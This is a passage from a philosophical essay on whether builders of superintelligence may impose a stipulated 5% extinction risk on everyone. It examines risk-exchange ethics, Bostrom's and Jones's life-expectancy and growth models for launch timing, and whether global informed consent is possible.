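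The remaining option is to pay everyone in advance. Even at $100,000 each, which seems low for a one-in-twenty chance of death, paying 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. The builders could answer that the chance of a far longer life is the compensation. McCarthy might allow this, because he looks at people's overall prospects beforehand, but if the gamble failed, nobody would receive the longer life.

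Nozick also asks whether society owes anything to the people it stops from taking risks. He worries about an epileptic who is barred from driving and has to pay for taxis, but who might never have hurt anyone. Yet he thinks neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very risky process. A ban on superintelligence looks more like the manufacturer's case.

### A fair exchange of risks

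Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when other considerations can override it. A larger benefit to somebody else can't be enough, because then a polluter could endanger the people next door whenever the rest of the country gained more than they lost. Requiring that each person at risk gain more than they lose would be too strict, because it would rule out ordinary car journeys, which endanger pedestrians without benefiting them.

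Hansson's solution is to consider the whole practice of driving instead of a single journey. Each person lets others drive nearby and gets to drive in return. People need not exchange the same kind of risk. Someone may live beside a factory whose products they never buy, while a stranger lives beside the factory that makes what they do buy. But an exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair, for instance if one class does all the dangerous jobs and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore concludes that a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

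The five per cent case does well by this standard in one respect, because it stipulates that the danger and the benefits fall equally on everyone. In reality, no company building superintelligence has a binding arrangement to share the gains with all 8 billion people. The standard also requires that people be able to grant each other the same permission. Society can allow billions of people to drive, but if just fourteen groups each started a project with an independent 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving all fourteen. The builders are therefore asking for a permission that they could not safely give to others.

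They might reply that society already lets a few firms do things it forbids to everyone else, such as running nuclear power stations. This is a fair point, because Hansson's rule doesn't strictly require that everybody be free to impose the same risk. But those firms work under rules that other people set, while a builder who decides alone to take the risk isn't part of any exchange.

### The charge of hypocrisy

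Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it is hard to oppose advanced AI on grounds of rights or duties "without hypocrisy", because its opponents also risk other people's lives every day. They might run somebody over while driving to work, or pass on the flu while talking to a friend. Decker thinks that a risk of killing others therefore can't settle the question by itself, and that anyone who starts debating which numbers to believe has already conceded that consequences are what matter.

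The first part is correct. Someone who says that nobody may ever put them at risk without permission, and then drives to work, is being inconsistent. But a defender of the right against risk needn't say that. McCarthy's example of a trivial risk is a one in ten million chance of killing someone by driving past them. A 5% risk is 500,000 times as large, so it isn't hypocritical to accept the first and reject the second. Drivers also exchange risks with each other, as Hansson's rule requires, whereas most people have no superintelligence project of their own and so impose no such risk in return.

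Paying attention to numbers doesn't make someone a consequentialist either. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas will kill ten people on average, so anyone who wants only to minimise expected deaths has to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could look at the same figures and refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

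### Pure benefits

The kind of benefit may matter as well as its size. Knutsson defines a pure benefit as one that doesn't reduce anything bad, and finds it especially hard to justify risking grave harm to one person for another's pure benefit. The hurried drive to hospital seems right because it spares the passenger chronic pain, but it would be outrageous to drive that way only to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Everyday examples of pure benefits are rarer than one might expect, since even entertainment can relieve boredom.

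Knutsson is mainly concerned with benefits to someone else, but in the five per cent case everyone at risk also stands to gain. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, on whose work he draws, gives an example in which the same person is harmed and benefits. A rich man who can't contact the people on an island flies over it and drops blocks of gold for them, and one block breaks an islander's arm. The islander keeps the gold and is better off overall, but still has a complaint. The case is different when a rescuer breaks an unconscious person's arm while dragging them out of a burning car, because the rescuer is saving them from something worse. If Shiffrin is right, a pure benefit may fail to justify a harm even when both go to the same person.

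Curing disease removes a harm, so it is plainly not a pure benefit, and Knutsson himself counts serious illness as a personal disaster. The same is true of most of what people hope for from a cure for ageing, because ageing brings pain, frailty and dementia. Preventing death is a less clear case. Many philosophers think death is bad mainly because it deprives people of good years, which could make extra years look like a pure benefit. But death in a failed AI project would be bad for the same reason, so it would be odd to call that death a grave harm and death from old age only a missed benefit.

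So the builders have a good answer to this objection when it comes to illness and frailty. Their answer is weaker for greater intelligence or for filling space with new happy beings, and those goals are closer to what Knutsson has in mind.

Relieving something bad still doesn't justify every risk. Knutsson points out that there are many ways to prevent personal disasters while endangering hardly anyone, such as sparing older people chronic joint pain. He also sees a possible moral problem when people put others at risk to prevent their own deaths, as a builder who hopes to escape ageing would. The driver on the way to hospital has no slower, safer way to help. If ordinary medicine could eventually reach the same cures, the builders could count in their favour only the illness and death they would prevent by reaching them sooner.

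## The argument that the gamble benefits those exposed to it

Reaching the same cures sooner could still be worth a great deal. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too, unless something changes that. Superintelligence might. The builders' best argument is therefore that the gamble benefits the people they expose to it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His earlier work did much to raise concern about extinction, but here he asks only what would be best for people who are already alive, leaving out all future generations. This is a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through the good or harm they do to particular people. In the online discussion of the paper, he describes this view only as a possible component of a more plausible one.

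### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison for the race to superintelligence than Russian roulette, which critics often use. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months without an operation. The operation might kill the patient on the table or give them many more years in better health. Mentioning only the danger of operating would be bad advice, because the patient is already in danger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

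He is right that the roulette analogy is misleading in one respect, because people can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, but they will still age and die if they refuse this gamble. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so the 400 million expected deaths in the five per cent case equal about six and a half years of ordinary deaths. That comparison makes the gamble look better than it is, since ordinary deaths fall mostly on older people, while extinction would kill all the children too. But it does show that a great many people will die if nothing is done.

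The surgery comparison fits some people much better than others. The heart patient has months to live, whereas the average person has about 40 years. A healthy 25-year-old is more like somebody in the early stages of a slow disease, whose doctor might well suggest waiting until surgeons get better at the operation. Whether and when to operate depends on how long the patient would live without surgery and how risky the operation is now compared with later. (A patient also consents to surgery, but Bostrom's point is about what would be good for the patient, not about who may decide.)

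### The simple model

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

Let x be the probability that launching kills everyone at once. Launching then gives each person a 1 − x chance of 1,400 years and an x chance of nothing, so it raises life expectancy if

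(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x greater than about 0.029, so launching raises life expectancy for any risk below about 97%.

The general version allows for a change in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Not launching is worth q₀/m₀ and launching is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, so launching is better if

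x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If the two kinds of life are equally good, the limit is again 97%. If life after a successful launch is twice as good, it rises to 98.6%.

These figures are not advice. When a reader compared the gamble with killing 97% of people for certain, Bostrom replied in the discussion that the model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy. That clarification is reasonable, although his table of limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He also said he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily.

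The limit is much lower on less generous assumptions. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, Bostrom's limit would be 33%. The limit also falls if people value later years less. If they discount each future year by 3%, a life with a yearly risk of death m is worth 1/(m + 0.03), which is about 18 for present lives and 33 for the much longer lives Bostrom assumes after success. The limit is then about 44%. Bostrom doesn't give that figure, but it follows from his assumptions. With both the 20-year gain and the 3% discount, the limit is about 15%.

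Even 15% is three times the risk in the 5% case. A 5% chance of immediate death takes two years off the average person's expected 40 remaining years, so the gamble would raise life expectancy if success added just over two years. By this measure, the gamble in the 5% case is well worth taking for nearly everyone. People who reject it need to say what is wrong with the measure, or why the benefit to someone isn't enough to justify forcing the gamble on them.

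### Waiting for a safer launch

A launch can be delayed, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research makes it less dangerous. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of a successful launch, so waiting also lowers the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The gain and the loss are nearly equal, and the best delay in the model is only eight months.

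The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop waiting. If r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, it follows from Bostrom's equations that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch once the risk is no higher than about 19%. If the risk halves each year, r is about 0.69 and the threshold is about 3.4%. With a starting risk of 5%, one should therefore launch at once in the first case and wait about seven months in the second. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work reduces it at a moderate rate, because very fast work soon brings the risk down to the threshold and nearly useless work leaves little reason to wait.

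So far the model treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40 years, which few people would accept. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the last, using a curve from health economics research. On that curve, a person would need about a 60% chance of winning to take the bet. This change lowers the acceptable risk only slightly. With a 3% discount and a life twice as good after success, the gamble is still worth taking in the model at a 50% risk, but not at 80%, if waiting would not reduce the risk.

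The most practical of Bostrom's models separates building the system from deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities. His slogan for building quickly and then pausing before wide deployment is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is 3.6 months, which would cut it to about 3.5%. If it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years.

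He also adds safety tests, so that people can launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would still pass four times out of five. He tries eight scenarios in which the risk is initially unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. When everyone follows the model's best policy, the average risk at launch ranges from about 4% to 21% across these scenarios.

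The advice to hurry depends heavily on the pause. If competition makes a pause unlikely, there is less reason to rush to the point where it would be useful. Bostrom admits that a leading company could pause only until its rivals caught up, and that current leads are a few months at most. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he worries that this might drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". This is a fair summary of the models, though readers will probably remember the slogan better.

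### More money or more life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Jones starts from wealth instead of lifespan and asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling a person's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or more, extra income cannot raise wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

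In Jones's first model, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. He says these risk figures are made up. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what they consume in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time incomes have risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, because the ratio is then five and a year of life is already worth about six times yearly consumption.

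His second model is closer to the five per cent case, because the whole risk comes at once. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live on average 100 years. With AI, incomes grow by 10% a year or become infinite immediately, and in some versions the death rate also halves, so people live on average 200 years. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking under Jones's model.

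| γ | 10% growth, same lifespan | Infinite income, same lifespan | 10% growth, lifespan doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for γ of 1 unappealing, and most people would probably agree that no amount of money justifies a 93% chance of extinction. In the other two rows, even infinite wealth barely justifies a risk of a few per cent. As Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. Longer life is different because it is measured in the same units as the risk. In his model, only a person's total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

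So if γ is 2 or 3, a 5% risk is too high for 10% growth alone but easily acceptable for a doubled lifespan. The builders' case therefore rests mainly on medicine. It would be far weaker for a company that promised only abundance or expected the medical benefits to come much later.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes people who are not yet born. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight makes his model more cautious. With infinite income and γ of 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too. This result assumes that without AI the death rate would never improve, however many centuries people had to work on it.

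In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that during the Covid pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In the version published as a book chapter, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national output each year on reducing the danger is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Anyone who uses his first paper to defend the gamble should also accept the later paper's case for spending heavily to reduce the risk.

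### Whose interests favour hurrying

People can disagree widely about the best launch date, even if one date is best on average. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, then by Bostrom's formula a person with 60 years left does best if the launch is delayed about 14 months. A person with 5 years left does best if it is immediate, since they have about a one in five chance of dying during that delay. Neither preference is unreasonable, but both people have to share a single launch date.

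Bostrom thinks fairness favours the older person. Many people who study public policy give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from the gamble and more to gain, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. Giving them extra weight therefore makes the best launch date earlier.

Someone could reply that the young deserve priority because they haven't yet had a full life. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond it. The old would then have little to gain from extra years, the young would have a normal life to lose, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem unattractive only because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, all of which superintelligence might remove.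 He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but it isn't clear that people so reluctant to give up time would want to risk all they have left on a launch.

Income also matters in Jones's model. Poor people should be more willing to gamble with their lives for a higher standard of living, because extra money does more for them. This may be true, but it is an uncomfortable argument for a rich company to use, and it assumes that the poor would receive the benefits. One reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what happens if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get the 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and under the simple model any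 risk of extinction above about 1 in 80,000 would be too high. Bostrom recognises that participants in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory, but he leaves this outside his analysis.

The interests of individuals and of humanity as a whole also conflict. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks than an impartial planner would. The average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while humanity's yearly chance of going extinct from other causes is presumably far lower, so waiting a year is much riskier for an individual than for the species. Builders can therefore sincerely want to survive and still move too fast for everyone else's good.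 Binder worries that spreading better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, presumably because selfish builders could respond by launching earlier.

### What the models leave out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want things not captured in a count of life-years. They may want their children to have happy lives, or the world not to end, or to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes, but answers that while concern for one's children favours waiting, concern for one's parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world. He says the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction, which he has put off and may never write.

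His last answer is the least satisfying. If what is good for people depends partly on what they want, and many living people want humanity to continue, then extinction is worse for them than the loss of their own remaining years. That preference has to be included in any analysis of their interests, not left to another paper, and including it could change the result a lot. One reader in the discussion rebuilt Bostrom's waiting model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with 19% after eight months, and people would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

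Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is harsher in the same discussion, comparing Bostrom's viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many people they kill to avoid it. This is unfair, since the model gives every living person equal weight. But Habryka also argues that hardly any politician would be indifferent if everyone became infertile and then lived happily until they died. Bostrom replies that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but as Habryka points out, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

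In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he has fewer years to lose than most people and, under the model, more reason to hurry. He may think the danger is much greater than 5%, or he may care about more than his own remaining years. Either way, his case suggests that age is a poor guide to which gambles people would choose.

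A different objection is that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Ordinary biotechnology might slow ageing, perhaps with help from weaker and safer AI. Some people also put their hopes in cryonics, which means freezing the dead in case later medicine can revive them. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch, since most of them could expect to live to see it. But as one reader complains in the discussion, he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replies that progress against ageing has been slow so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. His caution about ageing research and cryonics is reasonable, but a superintelligence project would take a great deal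 of money and talent, and it would be odd to call the gamble our only hope before spending comparable sums on the alternatives.

The models also assume that death is the worst outcome. Several readers point out that a few people who controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and that some lives are worse than no life. But Bostrom notes that a failed launch might not kill everybody. If failure were as bad for each person as 1,400 good years would be good, the simple model's limit would fall from 97% to about 49%, and the five per cent case would still be well below it.

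Habryka's remaining objection is that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom's defenders can reply that earlier generations never faced such a gamble, since no alchemist's potion had any real chance of working. But suppose that in 1800 someone had found a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Under the simple model, people should have used it, because 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years, more than most of them could expect. Under the model with a 3% discount rate, they should have refused it, but they should still have accepted a potion with a 40% chance of killing everyone.

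## Whether everyone's consent is needed or possible

Even if the potion of 1800 had been a good bet, it would have mattered whether people chose to drink it or somebody slipped it into the water supply. Models of life expectancy don't show whether it is acceptable to take the bet on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it, or who have refused.

### What consent does in medicine

Medicine has the most developed rules about consent. Doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, even to save her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a competent adult's refusal of a serious intervention holds even when her doctors recommend it, when other people would benefit, and when she had agreed several times before changing her mind. There is an exception for severe danger to third parties.

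Philosophers disagree about why a patient's refusal of treatment has so much force. Patients usually know their own interests best, but that can't be the whole reason, because some refusals are plainly bad for the patient. Another possible reason is that nobody should live under someone else's arbitrary control. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin adds that a client who dislikes the house an architect built can move out, but "I cannot move from my body." Nobody can move off the planet either, so a similar reason seems to apply to a gamble with everyone's life.

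A valid refusal also requires less understanding than valid consent. Suppose a patient turns down a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal isn't informed, but under current practice doctors still may not operate against his will. Some philosophers think they should be allowed to. If current practice is right, though, developers of superintelligence can't ignore people who object to it just because they are badly informed.

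Not everything needs full consent. Nurses take blood from patients who know almost nothing about the risks, and governments change traffic rules, which can affect far more lives, without asking each driver. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for full consent tends to grow with the danger, with how much the choice depends on disputed values, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. The five per cent case is extreme in all these ways. It carries a one-in-twenty chance of death, people disagree about whether a far longer life would be good, and nobody supervises the builders.

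### Whether people could validly agree

Consent is valid if the person giving it is competent, has the relevant information, understands it and is free to refuse. Information is easy to provide in the five per cent case, because the example specifies the odds and the outcomes. In reality nobody knows the odds, but this needn't rule out consent. Volunteers in early drug trials agree to the risk of side effects that no one has discovered yet, and bioethicists generally accept their consent as long as the researchers hide nothing.

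Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, make a similar point about nanomaterials, engineered materials whose health effects scientists don't yet fully understand. They think uncertainty calls for openly discussing what is unknown, and is no reason in principle to give up on consent. For Anthropic, that would include telling people about Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

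Consent also requires understanding, which is harder to achieve. People who join clinical trials tend to overestimate the benefits and play down the risks, and the promise of a far longer life seems likely to have the same effect. People would also find it hard to imagine what they were agreeing to. Some philosophers call a change a "transformative experience" if it is so deep that people can't grasp it beforehand, because it alters what they know or care about. Living for 1,400 years would surely be one. But having a first child may be one too, and it would be strange to say that nobody can consent to having a child.

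Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI safety, says that AI companies are running an experiment on 8 billion people. He argues that nobody can consent to it, because consent requires knowing what you are agreeing to and nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do.

Taken strictly, Yampolskiy's argument would also mean that nobody could consent to joining a drug trial or emigrating. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends the view that valid consent requires only a minimal understanding of what one is authorising. Somebody might meet that standard by thinking, "I have no idea what this machine will do, it may well kill me, and I accept that." But Yampolskiy is right that people would be unusually ignorant of what they were consenting to. A volunteer in a drug trial knows roughly how bad things could get and can leave at any time. A superintelligence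 might do worse things to people than kill them, and nobody could withdraw from it. His argument gives builders a reason to demand very careful consent, though I doubt it makes consent impossible. It also doesn't apply to the five per cent case, where everyone knows the only two possible outcomes.

The five per cent case fails on the freedom to refuse, because if the project goes ahead, a 25-year-old who says no faces exactly the same danger as the people who said yes. Spruit and colleagues remark that "reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives", and no leaflet or public meeting would give her an alternative. The builders could ask for her opinion, but that would count as asking for her consent only if her answer could change what happens to her. Desperation about ageing would not make consent invalid. A dying patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug has no decent alternative,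 but her consent to the drug is valid, and a 90-year-old could likewise freely say yes to the gamble.

### A veto for everyone

To give everybody that freedom, the builders would have to stop if anyone refused. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that a rule of actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that put them at risk. Among 8 billion people, somebody will always object, and even if only one in a million refused, there would be 8,000 vetoes.

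Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong idea for large projects. A patient's consent matters because she can stop the operation. If anyone near a proposed railway could stop it, hardly any railways would get built, and the same is true of nearly all other large projects. But if people can't stop the project, it is misleading to say that their informed consent was sought, because the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as Hansson writes in a passage quoted by Häggström.

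Hansson also objects that planners often can't tell exactly who will be affected, and that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished plan when they should help work out the alternatives. With superintelligence it is easy to tell who would be affected, but the second objection still applies. Someone who must choose between a 5% risk now and no project at all cannot ask for a 1% risk in twenty years.

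The veto problem is less serious for the five per cent case than it first appears. A rule could give people a veto only over projects that expose them to, say, more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. This would exempt most railways and power stations, but not the five per cent case. In practice the rule would ban gambles of that size, which many people would consider a good result, but it would also let one person with odd beliefs keep a cure for ageing from everybody else.

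The philosopher Jukka Varelius tries to save collective consent without giving everyone a veto over everything. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate even in group decisions, and that otherwise each person's say should depend on how much they have at stake. For example, someone who owns land that means nothing to them can't veto its use if other people need it to survive. This is a sensible way to decide about a railway that would destroy one family's home and slightly annoy another, but it is less helpful when everyone's life is at stake. A young person could claim the largest possible say because the gamble might kill her, and an old person could claim the same because he will die without it.

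Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change, raises the same problem. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, would affect people everywhere, and nobody could opt out. Wong (2016), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, agrees that it seems practically impossible to get everyone's explicit consent. But he argues that this alone doesn't make geoengineering illegitimate, because there are other kinds of consent. In his view, people who insist on explicit consent tend to assume that a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it has taken part in making it, which someone who prefers representative democracy need not accept.

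Wong's argument is mainly about political legitimacy. He accepts that people who make a legitimate decision still owe a moral justification to each person they put in danger. A government could therefore have the right to choose geoengineering and still owe a justification to anyone who might die from it.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains why a patient's answer is binding while the public's views on technology are usually only advisory. Most patients share medicine's aims, and they have already chosen to see a doctor. Doctors also describe the risks of a treatment in a fairly uniform way, so the patient only has to judge whether those risks are worth taking. With technology, people dispute the aims as well as the risks. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for instance, complained that the masts served only luxury. Asveld concludes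 that technology calls for a wider debate than medicine, but that each individual should have less authority over the result.

Asveld's reasons are much weaker in the five per cent case. The example stipulates the risk, so the only question left is whether it is worth taking, and Asveld thinks that is the question on which laypeople have authority. Unlike patients who go to a clinic, the 8 billion people at risk did not seek out the builders, and it would be odd if that gave them less right to refuse the danger.

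### Silence, purchases and guesses

A patient who holds out an arm to a nurse with a needle has tacitly consented. Such consent depends on a convention that both people understand, and the patient could easily have refused. Most people have said nothing to AI companies about superintelligence, but their silence isn't tacit consent of this kind, because nobody told them it would count as agreement.

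The philosopher David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He argued that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on Earth is even weaker evidence that people consent to a project that puts everyone at risk, because they have nowhere else to go.

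One could instead infer consent from the other risks people accept, much as Starr did when he compared skiing with electric power. Wong objects that this assumes people's values stay the same over time and across different parts of life. He also worries that it would hand the decision to whichever experts claimed to measure risk objectively. The inference wouldn't help the builders anyway, because hardly anyone accepts a one-in-twenty chance of immediate death in ordinary life.

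Spruit and colleagues allow that buying a product may be a way of consenting to its risks, although they think the quality of that consent depends on the relationship between buyer and seller, including how open the seller is. Someone who uses a chatbot may therefore have accepted the chance that it will give bad advice. But that isn't consent to the company's next project, any more than buying a tin of paint is consent to the manufacturer's new chemical plant. Even if it were, the user could consent only for herself, and a failed superintelligence would also kill her neighbour, who has never used a chatbot.

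Hypothetical consent supports the builders' case better. When doctors cannot find out what an unconscious patient wants, they treat her on the assumption that she would agree if she could. The builders could likewise argue that anyone who understood the odds would accept the gamble because it raises life expectancy.

It is far from clear that people would accept such a risk. Häggström imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would take for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects most would find the question crazy and would not accept even 1%. This is a guess, and people might change their minds on reflection. But he is right that it would be paternalistic to insist that they are confused about what they want. I suspect well-informed people would disagree. A healthy mother of young children and a widower with a year to live could study the same figures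 and give different answers without either making a mistake.

Wong notes that even if everyone would agree to the gamble given enough information, their hypothetical consent may be redundant. If they would agree because the gamble is good for them, the builders are appealing to the benefit, and they could do that without mentioning consent. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent only when they can't get actual consent, and they don't use it to overrule a patient who is awake and refuses.

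Gratitude after a successful gamble would be poor evidence that the builders had been right to take it, because if it had failed, nobody would have been alive to object. The builders may still hope for that gratitude, and perhaps most people would feel it.

### Children and people not yet born

More than 2 billion people are children, and the youngest can't consent to anything. In medicine, their parents usually decide for them and should do so in the child's interest. Parents may agree to an operation with a 5% death rate if their child is gravely ill. An operation that risky is much harder to justify for a healthy eight-year-old in the hope of giving her a longer old age, because ageing won't kill her in the ten years before she can decide for herself. The parents of a dying child could reasonably accept the gamble on superintelligence, but they can't accept it for their own child alone,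 so they would also be accepting it for the healthy eight-year-old.

People who don't exist yet can't agree or refuse, so, as Wong points out, no project that affects later generations could meet a strict rule of explicit consent. The rule would also forbid leaving superintelligence unbuilt, since that affects later generations too.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, reaches a similar conclusion about heritable gene editing. He thinks the debate over future people's consent is confused, and that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict the practice. This seems right, but future people may still have interests that count for or against a project, even though nobody can ask their permission.

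### Who decides about the surgery

Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence to heart surgery, where the patient who risks death is normally the one who consents. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent", which he takes as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes the most momentous action in history. He doesn't demand that everyone agree, which might be "a bit much" even for him and would amount to a blanket prohibition.

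In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit raised a related objection. Using the analogy of surgery, he said that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences and leaves a utilitarian planner to decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but somebody can still analyse the tradeoffs to help her choose. Likewise, one can work out how different launch dates would affect people without saying who ought to pick the date. He added that the actual decision will probably come from processes that are not fully legitimate, so the main question may be how the people involved should try to influence it.

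This is a fair answer to the charge of elitism, because a doctor who explains the odds of surgery isn't forcing anyone to have it. But a patient who has heard the best possible case for surgery may still refuse, so the analysis can't justify a launch by itself.

The larger difficulty is that 8 billion patients would have to share one operation. If 60% of them wanted it, the surgeon would be operating on 3.2 billion people who hadn't agreed. A vote won by Häggström's solid majority might make the decision democratic, but it wouldn't supply the consent of the people who voted against it. Häggström concedes this in his earlier paper, where he says the medical idea of consent doesn't suit projects of this size and calls instead for collective consent through elections.

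### Delay without consent

Builders of superintelligence can reply that nobody has consented to waiting, either. Some people who will die tomorrow would gladly have taken the gamble. If a lack of consent counts against launching, builders can fairly ask why it doesn't also count against waiting.

Some people would not consent to launching a superintelligence, and others would not consent to delaying it. If both options required everyone's consent, both would be wrong, even though one of them has to happen. Anyone who thinks consent is essential therefore has to explain why launching requires it but waiting doesn't.

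The usual explanation is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagines a rescue party driving to save five people from a rising tide. If the rescuers hear of one man in danger somewhere else and can't reach everyone in time, they may leave him to die. But if he is trapped on the road ahead, they may not drive over him to reach the five. He hasn't agreed to die in either case, yet the rescuers wrong him only if they run him over. On this view, launching a superintelligence that kills people is like running the man over, while letting people die by not launching it is like leaving him to die elsewhere.

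The comparison isn't exact, since the gamble endangers the same people it is supposed to save. But a transfusion would also save a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it, and doctors still may not force it on her. Many consequentialists think that if two courses of action lead to equally bad deaths, it makes no difference in itself whether someone causes those deaths or lets them happen. For them, consent can't settle the matter, so they compare outcomes instead.

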